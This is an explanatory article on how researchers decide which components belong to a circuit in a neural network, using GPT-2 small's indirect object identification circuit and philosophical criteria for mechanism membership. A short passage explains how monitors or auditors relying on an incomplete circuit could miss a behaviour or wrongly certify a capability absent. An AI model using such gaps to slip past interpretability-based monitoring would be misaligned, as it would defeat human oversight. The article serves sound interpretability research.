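# Deciding which components belong to a mechanism inside a trained neural network

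## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for a component to belong to one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. The explanation is usually a circuit, a small set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. Engineers choose the training procedure, but it sets the network's millions or billions of parameters automatically, and no one assigns functions to particular parts. Researchers have to work out those functions afterwards, mostly by disabling or altering a part and seeing what happens to the output.

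That method can miss components because networks contain redundant parts. Some components duplicate the work of others, and some contribute little until another fails, so an unchanged output after removing a component does not show that the component was idle. Philosophers of science have worked since the early 2000s on a similar problem in biology, which is how to separate the working parts of a cell or a brain from everything else inside it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers have made too little use of that work.

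### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing. For example, if the text is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the logit for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

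Between the input and the logits, each token position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Two kinds of component read from it and write to it. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" at the current position and compares it with a "key" at that position and each earlier one. Where the two match well, the head gives the position a high weight ("attends" to it) and copies a transformed version of its content, the "value", to the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there, for instance by supplying a fact about a landmark the text has named.

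Neither kind of component overwrites the stream. Each adds to it, so that for layer $\ell$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention heads have made their additions. The final stream is therefore the encoded input plus the sum of everything the heads and MLPs have written. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the logits are a linear function of that sum, and a researcher can calculate how much any one head directly adds to the lead of "Mary" over "John".

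In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures of success because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. The effect of that same amount on a probability depends on the rest of the model. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Later components read a stream that contains the output of all the earlier ones, so researchers can draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. The nodes can be as coarse as attention heads or as fine as single neurons (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*). A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges.

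Being a subgraph is a very weak condition. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which allows 2<sup>144</sup> different sets of heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) also require a circuit to be "responsible for some behavior", but researchers disagree about how strict that condition is. Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that looks for *minimal* sets of components sufficient to reproduce a capability. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set, and test only whether the set is sufficient.

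### Ablation and patching

Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To learn what a component contributes, researchers have to interfere with it. The simplest way is ablation, which has several kinds, all of which replace the component's output with something uninformative.

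- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Example: wipe out whatever one attention head writes at the final "to", and see how much of the lead of "Mary" over "John" goes with it.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Example: average the head's output over many sentences with other names in them, which preserves the information that some name should come next and removes the information about which.
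- Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one different input. Example: use what the head writes when the text is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Later components may depend on a component's average output as a constant offset, so setting that output to zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead.

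Activation patching generalises the third kind. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations (the numbers its components produce), then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The researcher then measures how much the model's prediction shifts between "Rome" and "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where in the model the landmark affects the prediction.

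The procedure has two directions, and the result of one doesn't imply the result of the other. If the Colosseum prompt is the "clean" one, noising puts a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run to see whether "Rome" disappears, which tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run to see whether "Rome" comes back, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

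Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the second prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark would stay the same and the language would change, so the experiment would find the parts that handle language and could miss those that recall where the Colosseum stands.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task for which Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit in GPT-2 small. The first clause introduces two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver (the subject), and the model should complete the sentence with the other (the indirect object). The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it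 was higher in 99.3% of them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, and GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of its prompts correctly. That figure is lower, presumably because the right name there has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output what remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something close to this. They started from the logits and worked backwards, using a form of patching that changes a head's influence only on chosen later components. The table lists all 26 heads, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

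| Class | Heads | Job on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
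| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of the name moving normally; take it over when the name movers are gone |

The evidence for some of these jobs is strong. When Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads' output a false signal about both the position and the identity of the repeated name, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as firmly as it had favoured "Mary". For the negative name movers, they only guess that lowering the model's confidence avoids heavy penalties when the model is wrong.

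Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check for missed copies, they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up most of the loss, an example of self-repair. The team added eight of these heads to the circuit, choosing ones that belonged to no other class and whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, a selection they call arbitrary.

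The circuit contains no MLPs because the researchers left them intact in their main experiments. In early trials, GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP after the first.

### What membership would be

Philosophers call a part constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism for that phenomenon. We can ask this about the backup heads in IOI, or about the MLPs, which GPT-2 small can do without individually but not together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for that phenomenon. The definition of a circuit also used "responsible", and the word is no clearer here.

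By this definition, a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, and relevance to that something fixes its boundaries. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use the roundworm as an example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, writing that "There is no mechanism of the worm", only mechanisms for what the worm does, such as backing away from a touch on the head. Likewise, there is no mechanism of GPT-2 small, only mechanisms for what the model does. Head 5.5 is an induction head, a type that researchers first described as continuing repeated sequences. In IOI, it supplies information about position. Asking whether head 5.5 belongs to a mechanism therefore requires specifying what the mechanism is for.

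Small changes to the behaviour being explained can change which components belong to the circuit. If the behaviour is that the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", a component that raises the logits of all names equally falls outside the circuit, because it doesn't change the difference between them. If the behaviour is instead that the model gives "Mary" a high probability, the same component matters a good deal. The negative name movers are harder to classify. They reduce the logit difference, which makes them odd members of a circuit for producing it, but an explanation of why the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49% could hardly omit them.

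Craver and colleagues think that debate in their field stalled because people confused three questions: what words such as "component" mean, what evidence would establish that a part is relevant, and what facts about the world make it relevant. The same questions arise for circuits, and they can be confused even when the phenomenon is fixed.

Interpretability researchers use "component" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues use it for an attention head at a particular token position, so a head can belong to the circuit only at the final "to". Many researchers prefer "features", patterns of activation that each correspond to one recognisable concept, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They think the useful division depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling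 outputs or detecting deception. To compare criteria for membership, it is enough to define a component as any part of a network on which an experimenter can intervene separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

Altering a set of components and seeing the output change does not establish that the behaviour needs that set, or that no other set would have done as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore objects to describing a successful patching experiment as the discovery of *the* mechanism, as researchers often do. Negative results can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that when backup heads compensate for an ablated name mover, the name mover looks less important than it is.

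How well a circuit scores for reproducing the full model's behaviour also depends on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), switching from mean to resample ablation of the heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the circuit's score, even though the circuit contains the same heads. If membership is a fact about the model, at least one of the scores is an imperfect guide to it.

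More data may not settle what makes a component part of a circuit. A researcher who had run every possible ablation on GPT-2 small could still be unsure whether the backup name movers belong. If a component belongs because of what it does on an ordinary run, they have little claim to membership. If it belongs because of what it would do when other parts fail, they do belong. Heimersheim and Nanda admit that backup behaviour "does not fit well into our attempts of defining a circuit".

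Which components count as members matters to anyone who acts on a circuit. If an engineer tried to remove the IOI behaviour by deleting only the three name movers, believing they performed all of its final step, about 95% of the logit difference would remain. A monitor that read only those heads would miss the behaviour whenever other heads produced the answer. Including too many components also causes problems, because the extra ones probably do other work in the model, and editing them would disrupt it.

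Auditors have the most at stake. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that testing alone cannot rule out failures on unfamiliar inputs. They cite CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted the error, but it made sense once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. The circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so they wrote prompts that repeat both names, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

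Barez and colleagues say that verifying that a model lacks a capability is one of the jobs that most need mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Leaving a component out of the circuit is the worst kind of error for this job, because an auditor who disables the incomplete circuit may certify that the capability is absent when the remaining components can still produce it.

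## What do interventionist accounts of mechanism require of a component?

To avoid that error, an auditor needs a criterion for deciding which components belong to the mechanism. The most prominent candidate in philosophy is mutual manipulability (MM), which Carl Craver proposed in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers learn what a part of the brain does by damaging it, stimulating it or recording from it. Under MM, a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. Critics argued that no one could change the phenomenon in the way Craver required, and in 2021 he and two co-authors replaced MM with a revised criterion. Both versions rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of what counts as changing something.

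### Ideal interventions

According to Woodward's interventionism, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X. The intervention has to be of the right kind. For example, a fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, but the needle doesn't cause the storm. To test this, someone would have to move the needle by hand without changing the air pressure.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, quotes Woodward's (2003) four conditions for an intervention I on X with respect to Y. In the examples below, X is the output of head 9.9 (one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit) at the final "to", and Y is the lead of "Mary" over "John".

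- I1: I causes X. Example: the researcher's code overwrites the head's output with a saved value.
- I2: While I operates, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes. Example: the head now writes the saved value whatever it reads from the stream.
- I3: I affects Y only by way of X. Example: the code touches no other head and doesn't alter the logits directly. Later heads may respond to the new output, because they lie between X and Y.
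- I4: I is statistically independent of anything that influences Y by a route that bypasses X. Example: the researcher doesn't reserve the intervention for sentences that the model finds hard anyway.

These conditions are easier to meet in a trained network than in a brain. A drug may leak from one brain region into the next, whereas a researcher can overwrite exactly one activation in GPT-2 small and let the model recompute everything after it. Choosing X is harder, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and deleting it can affect how the model processes all of them.

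Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* describes one remedy, called iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a simple classifier to read one property from the model's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. They delete the direction in the activations that the classifier relied on, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. If the model then does worse at its task, it was probably using that property. This comes closer to Woodward's ideal than deleting a neuron does, because it leaves unrelated information in place.

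Even an ideal intervention may have no visible effect. If backup heads make up for the loss of head 9.9, the lead of "Mary" hardly changes. The intervention still satisfies I3, because the backup heads' response is part of the route from 9.9 to the logits. Woodward's definition of a *direct* cause deals with this by holding all the other variables fixed while X changes, but Craver's criterion doesn't include this step.

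### Mutual manipulability

Craver describes a mechanism as a system S that does something, ψ, through parts X that each do something, φ. For example, S could be a roundworm and ψ its backing away from a touch on the head. X might then be a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML, and φ is the neuron's firing. In GPT-2 small, S is the model, ψ is indirect object identification, and X might be an attention head.

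Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the conditions of MM. What X does is constitutively relevant to what S does if

1. X is a part of S;
2. some ideal intervention on φ changes ψ, so that setting φ to $\varphi_1$ gives ψ the value $f(\varphi_1)$;
3. some ideal intervention on ψ changes φ, so that setting ψ to $\psi_1$ gives φ the value $g(\psi_1)$.

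Neuroscientists test condition 2 from the bottom up. They destroy the neuron and see whether the worm still retreats from a touch, or stimulate the neuron with current and see whether the worm retreats without one. They test condition 3 from the top down, by tapping the worm's head and recording from the neuron.

Craver wanted manipulability in both directions because each direction rules out some non-components that the other would admit. People can't complete a word from its first letters if their heart has stopped, but giving them the task doesn't change their heartbeat. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, reports that Craver therefore treats the heartbeat as a background condition and not as a component. Craver also excludes blood flow in the brain, which rises when people do a mental task, because preventing the rise doesn't stop them from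 doing the task.

His official rule is weaker than these verdicts. Let B stand for "changing φ changes ψ", T for "changing ψ changes φ", and R for "φ is relevant to ψ". For a part of S, Craver asserts

$$B \wedge T \Rightarrow R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg B \wedge \neg T \Rightarrow \neg R.$$

A part is relevant if both manipulations work and irrelevant if neither does. If only one works, the part's relevance is indeterminate, as Craver and colleagues confirm in a footnote. But only one manipulation works for the heartbeat, and the same is true of the blood flow, so by the rule as written, Craver had no grounds for excluding either.

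Mixed results should be common in neural networks. GPT-2 small still does the IOI task well when any single MLP after the first is removed. If the activity of such an MLP varies with the names in the sentence, T holds, but B fails or holds only weakly. A head would resemble the heartbeat if it wrote the same constant on every sentence and later components relied on it. Removing the head would damage the behaviour, but changing the sentence would not change the head's output. MM does not settle whether the MLP or the head is a component.

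### Why no one can intervene on the whole

Condition 3 has a deeper problem. Suppose a researcher intervenes on ψ, the whole of what the model does when it picks "Mary", and the activity φ of head 9.9 changes. Craver and his critics agree that a whole can't cause its own parts to do anything, or the reverse, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The philosopher David Lewis's example was that speaking a sentence doesn't cause speaking the first half of it. The intervention I could be connected to ψ and φ in three ways:

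- $I \rightarrow \psi \rightarrow \varphi$, in which the whole causes a change in its part;
- $I \rightarrow \varphi \rightarrow \psi$, in which the part causes a change in the whole;
- $\varphi \leftarrow I \rightarrow \psi$, in which I changes both by separate routes.

The ban on causation between parts and wholes rules out the first two structures. The remaining one violates I3, because I reaches φ without going through ψ. So there is no ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts, and condition 3 is impossible to satisfy. Philosophers call an intervention that changes more than its target "fat-handed". Interventions on wholes are necessarily fat-handed, since a whole can't change unless at least one of its parts does.

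Kistler credits the result to Felipe Romero (2015) and to Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016), and notes that Baumgartner and Gebharter didn't question bottom-up interventions. Romero, who drew on work by Bert Leuridan (2012), presented the problem as a contradiction. If a researcher could change φ by an ideal intervention on ψ, then by Woodward's theory ψ would cause φ, which Craver denies. Leuridan responded by accepting that constitutive relevance is a kind of causal relevance.

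Neuroscientists run top-down experiments all the time, which makes it strange to hear that they are impossible. Gualtiero Piccinini made this complaint in a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*. In the comments, Baumgartner listed the five premises of the argument and asked which one Piccinini rejected:

- constitution is not causation;
- a phenomenon depends on its constituents but is not identical to them;
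- Woodward's theory of causation is correct;
- an intervention on X must not reach Y except through X;
- causal routes differ whenever they run through different variables.

Piccinini answered that some routes are partly causal and partly constitutive. For example, someone who pushes a shopping cart also moves the groceries in it with the same push. Baumgartner replied that no one had defined such a mixed route, and that on Woodward's theory the intervention would still count as a cause of both variables.

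Romero said in the discussion that he had attacked one way of formalising MM but wanted to keep the idea behind it. That seems about right. No one doubts that we can learn something by recording from a worm's neurons while tapping it, or from GPT-2 small's heads while running it on IOI sentences. The argument shows only that these experiments aren't ideal interventions on a whole, so MM needs a different account of what they are.

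### Relevance as causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues supply one by treating the phenomenon as a process with a beginning and an end. The input $\psi_{in}$ is the tap on the worm's head, the output $\psi_{out}$ is the backward movement, and the mechanism is whatever leads from one to the other. A researcher who taps the worm intervenes on $\psi_{in}$, which is distinct from the neuron's firing and can cause it in the ordinary way. This gives a structure that the critics had left out:

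$$I \rightarrow \psi_{in} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \varphi \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \psi_{out}.$$

A transformer predicting a single token fits this description better than a worm does. Its computation runs layer by layer from the tokens to the logits, and no layer can influence an earlier one. For IOI, $\psi_{in}$ is the sentence and $\psi_{out}$ is the higher logit for the right name.

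Craver and colleagues then propose that constitutive relevance *is* causal betweenness. On this view, a component belongs to the mechanism if $\psi_{in}$ contributes to what the component does, and what it does contributes to $\psi_{out}$. They offer this as a thesis about what makes a component relevant, not as a test for relevance.

Which heads belong to the IOI circuit depends on what "contributes" means. In 1956, Hans Reichenbach defined betweenness by probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if C is more probable given B than given A, and if A makes no further difference to the probability of C once B is known. Wesley Salmon objected that a cause can produce an effect through a step that made the effect less likely, as when a shot goes in off the referee's head. The negative name mover heads similarly work against the right answer on most sentences, so Reichenbach's definition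 would probably exclude them. Craver and colleagues side with Salmon and require a continuous process from cause to effect, though they leave open what such a process consists of.

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object that if the phenomenon is a relation between input and output, as in the new account, then changing the input doesn't change the phenomenon. Tapping the worm only triggers its response, and one would have to rewire its brain to change the response itself. Likewise, typing another sentence into GPT-2 small changes only the input, and one would have to retrain the model to change how it handles IOI sentences. They conclude that Craver and colleagues have turned constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, when MM was supposed to show that the two differ. This objection may not matter to someone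 who only wants to know which heads to include in a circuit.

Krickel offers another way to rescue MM, which is to divide the phenomenon into stages. A component is relevant if it is a spatial part of the system, an earlier stage of the phenomenon affects it, and it affects a later stage. Her example is a mouse swimming in a pool to find a hidden platform. The place where the experimenter puts the mouse in the pool affects the later activity of its hippocampus, which in turn affects when the mouse finds the platform. The mouse's stomach meets neither causal condition. Stages and components can occupy different regions of space and time, so they can cause one another without the problem of a whole acting on its own parts.

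Kistler objects that causal betweenness eliminates levels. If a mechanism is just a causal chain, then each link is itself a finer chain, down to the most basic events. Attention heads would then be just labels for stretches of arithmetic. He proposes that researchers first identify the causes and effects of each candidate component, using interventions and measurements suited to its level, such as a probe for the worm and an electrode for the neuron. They then combine the results and use facts about location and timing to decide what is part of what. In practice, his proposal and Krickel's call for much the same experiments as that of Craver and colleagues, in which researchers set the input and read the component, and set the component and read the output.

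### The four conditions, and one name mover head

Craver and colleagues call their new criterion matched interlevel experiments (MIE). Meeting its four conditions is sufficient to establish that a component X and its activity φ are relevant. They developed the criterion with worms and bicycles in mind, so the right-hand column of the table and the worked example after it are this reference's own application to neural networks.

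| Condition | What it requires | Operation on a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i (inhibition) | When $\psi_{in}$ is in place and an intervention prevents or inhibits φ, $\psi_{out}$ changes or fails to occur | Run the model on a task prompt, ablate the component and measure the change in output |
| CR1e (stimulation) | When an intervention stimulates φ, $\psi_{out}$ occurs | Run the model on a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour, patch in the component's activation from a task prompt and see whether the behaviour appears |
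| CR2* (observation) | When an experimenter sets up $\psi_{in}$ and detects $\psi_{out}$, φ is also detectable | Run the intact model on task prompts and record the component's activity where the model succeeds |
| Matching | The activity in CR1i and CR1e is of the same kind as the activity in CR2*, and their values overlap | Keep the component's activations within the range it shows on task prompts |

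The matching condition is new, and Craver and colleagues motivate it with two ways the other conditions could mislead. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both count as "activating" the neuron, but they are different activities, so the experiment doesn't show that the bursts have any effect. The second case concerns degree. Touching the worm makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can poison and kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair can't stimulate it enough to do that. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap.

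To apply MIE to head 9.9, we first have to specify its activity. Let φ be attending from the final "to" to the name that occurs only once, and writing output that raises that name's logit.

**Observation (CR2\*).** An attention head always writes something, so detecting its activity requires a comparison. A suitable control is "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which repeats neither name. Head 9.9 should favour "Mary" on the original sentence but should not consistently favour either name on the control. Wang and colleagues observed this activity in the name movers on IOI sentences, so 9.9 meets the condition.

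To test stimulation (CR1e), the researcher runs the model on the control sentence and patches in the output that head 9.9 produced on the original. Across many sentences, with the order of the names varied, the two names should have about equal logits before the patch. Because the logits are close to a linear function of everything the heads write, the patch should put "Mary" ahead by roughly as much as 9.9 directly contributes on the original sentence, unless later heads counteract it. We can therefore expect 9.9 to pass.

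But the result depends on the starting sentence. If the control had been "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the model would have started with "John" ahead by a logit difference of about 3.56. A single head might then only narrow that gap, so the same head would fail the test. Craver and colleagues state their conditions most simply for things that are either on or off, and refer to work by Judea Pearl for quantities that vary by degree. A logit difference varies by degree, so researchers still have to decide how large a shift counts.

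To test inhibition (CR1i), the researcher ablates 9.9 on the original sentence. Because of the backup heads, ablating even all three name movers reduces the model's average lead for the right name by only 5%. Any change in the output satisfies CR1i, so 9.9 passes if ablating it alone produces a small but reliable change. If the condition required the behaviour to disappear, even the three name movers together would fail. One of the least controversial members of the circuit therefore qualifies only because MIE sets no minimum size for the effect.

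The patch used for stimulation satisfies Matching automatically because it came from a real IOI sentence, whereas multiplying the head's output by ten would not. Matching is harder to apply to inhibition. Taken literally, it restricts which activity the researcher inhibits but not what replaces it, so even zero ablation would pass, although 9.9 may never write zero. Millière and Buckner give a reason to be stricter, which is that the change in behaviour shouldn't be explicable as a mere disturbance that takes the model away from the conditions it was trained on.

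But under a strict rule, a researcher can't fully silence a head, because the head must keep doing only what it does on the task. If the replacement has to come from another IOI sentence, such as one in which Bob gives a drink to Alice, head 9.9 still does its usual job and promotes "Alice". The experiment usefully shows that the lead of "Mary" depends on *which* name 9.9 promotes, but it changes the head's activity without stopping it.

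Head 9.9 therefore meets all four conditions if "alteration" is read leniently, at least for the sentences tested. Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events and say it still needs to be extended to types of mechanism. A proposed circuit describes a type of mechanism because it is meant to explain IOI in general, but a head could lie between input and output on one sentence and do nothing on another.

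### What the conditions have to establish

Baumgartner and Casini ask what "causally between" means, and the answer affects how much each of the four conditions matters. It could mean that φ lies on a causal path from $\psi_{in}$ to $\psi_{out}$, so that some change in the input changes φ and some change in φ changes the output. They point out that CR2* and either CR1i or CR1e would be enough to establish such a path. Head 9.9 would then qualify on observation and stimulation alone, its weak ablation result wouldn't matter, and matching would serve no purpose.

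In a transformer, this reading counts almost every component as part of the mechanism. For almost any head, some change to the names in the prompt will alter its output at least slightly, and a large enough change to its output will alter the logits. Nearly all of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would therefore count as parts of the mechanism for IOI.

Alternatively, "between" could mean that an actual process runs from the input through φ to the output, so that the values the input gives to φ are the ones that affect the output. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose that hair grows only when testosterone falls below some threshold, and that the drug can't lower it that far. The drug affects testosterone, and testosterone affects hair growth, but the drug will never make hair grow by lowering testosterone. This reading explains why Craver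 and colleagues added Matching. It is also more useful for circuits, because it excludes heads that could affect the answer only if someone forced them into states that no IOI sentence produces. Baumgartner and Casini use a counterexample to argue that MIE still can't guarantee such a process. They also reject as incoherent a looser reading that would admit fixed supports, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket.

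### Can MIE exclude anything?

Baumgartner and Casini's other main complaint is that MIE can show that something is a component but never that it isn't. A candidate that fails some or all of the four conditions may still belong to the mechanism. Craver wrote in 2007 that a good constitutive explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components. Baumgartner and Casini reply that we can't use a criterion that excludes nothing to determine when an explanation has met the "only" half of that standard.

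Baumgartner and Casini take their example from the debate over whether devices outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. One philosopher has used MIE to argue that a wearable holographic display is part of the cognitive process by which its user predicts protein structures. They object that MIE can't be a neutral test, because it could support such a claim but never count against one.

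Craver and colleagues deny that this is a retreat. They say that MM was only ever a sufficient condition too, because Craver stated it with "if", never "if and only if", and gave counterexamples to show that it wasn't necessary. They think Baumgartner and Casini misplaced a negation in an earlier paper, taking Craver to mean that a part is irrelevant unless *both* manipulations work, when he had written that it is irrelevant if *neither* does.

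They are right about the negation, but it doesn't settle the matter. The rule that a part is irrelevant if neither manipulation works is logically equivalent to

$$R \Rightarrow B \vee T,$$

which means that a relevant part must pass at least one of the two tests. That is a necessary condition, though a weaker one than the sufficient condition, which demands both. So MM as Craver wrote it had a limited power to exclude, and mixed results fell into the gap between the two conditions. Baumgartner and Casini add that Craver used it more boldly than that when he ruled out blood flow. MIE has no rule for irrelevance, so it lacks even the limited power.

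Craver and colleagues claim only that passing the tests is sufficient for being a component, because they accept that some genuine components will fail them. For example, removing one of two healthy kidneys changes nothing because the other compensates. If failing a test were enough for exclusion, the criterion would exclude redundant parts.

They could restore the old rule in a new form by excluding any component that fails all three tests of inhibition, stimulation and observation. That would keep the kidney, whose activity is observable, but it would exclude little in a transformer, where almost every head responds at least slightly to a change of names. A researcher would have to set a threshold for each test, and neither MM nor MIE provides one. Krickel's definition does exclude components, because she states it as "if and only if". No De-Coupling, the rival theory that Baumgartner and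 Casini defend, also excludes them.

A researcher building a circuit can use MIE to justify adding a head but never to justify leaving one out. This is a limitation for auditors, who need to know what can safely be left out.

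## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality measure?

Circuit researchers usually decide what to leave out by testing a whole set of components at once. They ablate everything outside the set and measure how well the remaining components do the task. Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by three criteria of this kind. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the full model, *complete* if it contains all the components the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains no irrelevant ones.

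All three criteria use $F(C)$, the average logit difference when the heads in a circuit C run normally and the researchers replace every other head's output with its average. They take that average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. For the full model M, $F(M)$ is 3.56.

### The definitions on a three-part model

Wang and colleagues explain the criteria with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. In a simpler version with three components, A and B each compute the right answer and D does nothing. The model succeeds (F = 4) if either A or B is intact and fails (F = 0) if both are gone.

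Faithfulness is the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

where smaller is better. If C contains only A, the gap is |4 − 4| = 0. The circuit is perfectly faithful although it omits B, which does exactly the same work as A.

Completeness is meant to catch this omission. It requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when researchers remove the same components from both. Writing $C \setminus K$ for C without a set K of its components, the incompleteness score is

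$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|,$$

and a complete circuit keeps this gap small whichever K the researchers choose. Take the circuit that contains only A and let K be A. The circuit is now empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4, so the incompleteness score is 4. The circuit {A, B} has no such problem. Removing either component leaves both circuit and model at 4, and removing both components leaves them at 0. When K is empty, the formula reduces to the one for faithfulness, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

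The full model trivially passes both tests, which is why there has to be a third. A circuit is minimal if for every component v in it there is some set K of its other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, v has to make a difference at least once, possibly after other components have gone. In the circuit {A, B, D}, removing A alone changes nothing because B covers for it. But if K is B, removing A as well takes the score from 4 to 0, so A passes with a score of 4. By symmetry B passes too. D fails, because removing it makes no difference whatever K is. Stricter definitions, which ask for the smallest faithful set, would keep only one of A and B.

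Completeness has to hold for every K, whereas minimality needs only one suitable K per component. A single K that fails the test therefore proves that a circuit is incomplete, and a single suitable K justifies keeping a component. Proving that a circuit is complete, or that a component should be excluded, requires an exhaustive search over K. So these criteria can exclude components, which matched interlevel experiments cannot, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

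### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which means that it achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Testing completeness was harder because a set of 26 heads has 2<sup>26</sup> subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running both an ablated circuit and an ablated model on many sentences. At one second per subset, testing them all would take over two years, and every extra head would double that time. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for bad cases in three ways: choosing K at random, removing whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, and running a greedy search. The greedy search built K one head at a time, each time drawing ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adding the one whose removal most changed the circuit's score.

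Random sets and whole classes gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The true worst case could be larger, since the search covered only a tiny fraction of the subsets. The algorithm, as printed in the paper's appendix, also maximises the change in the circuit's score rather than the gap between circuit and model.

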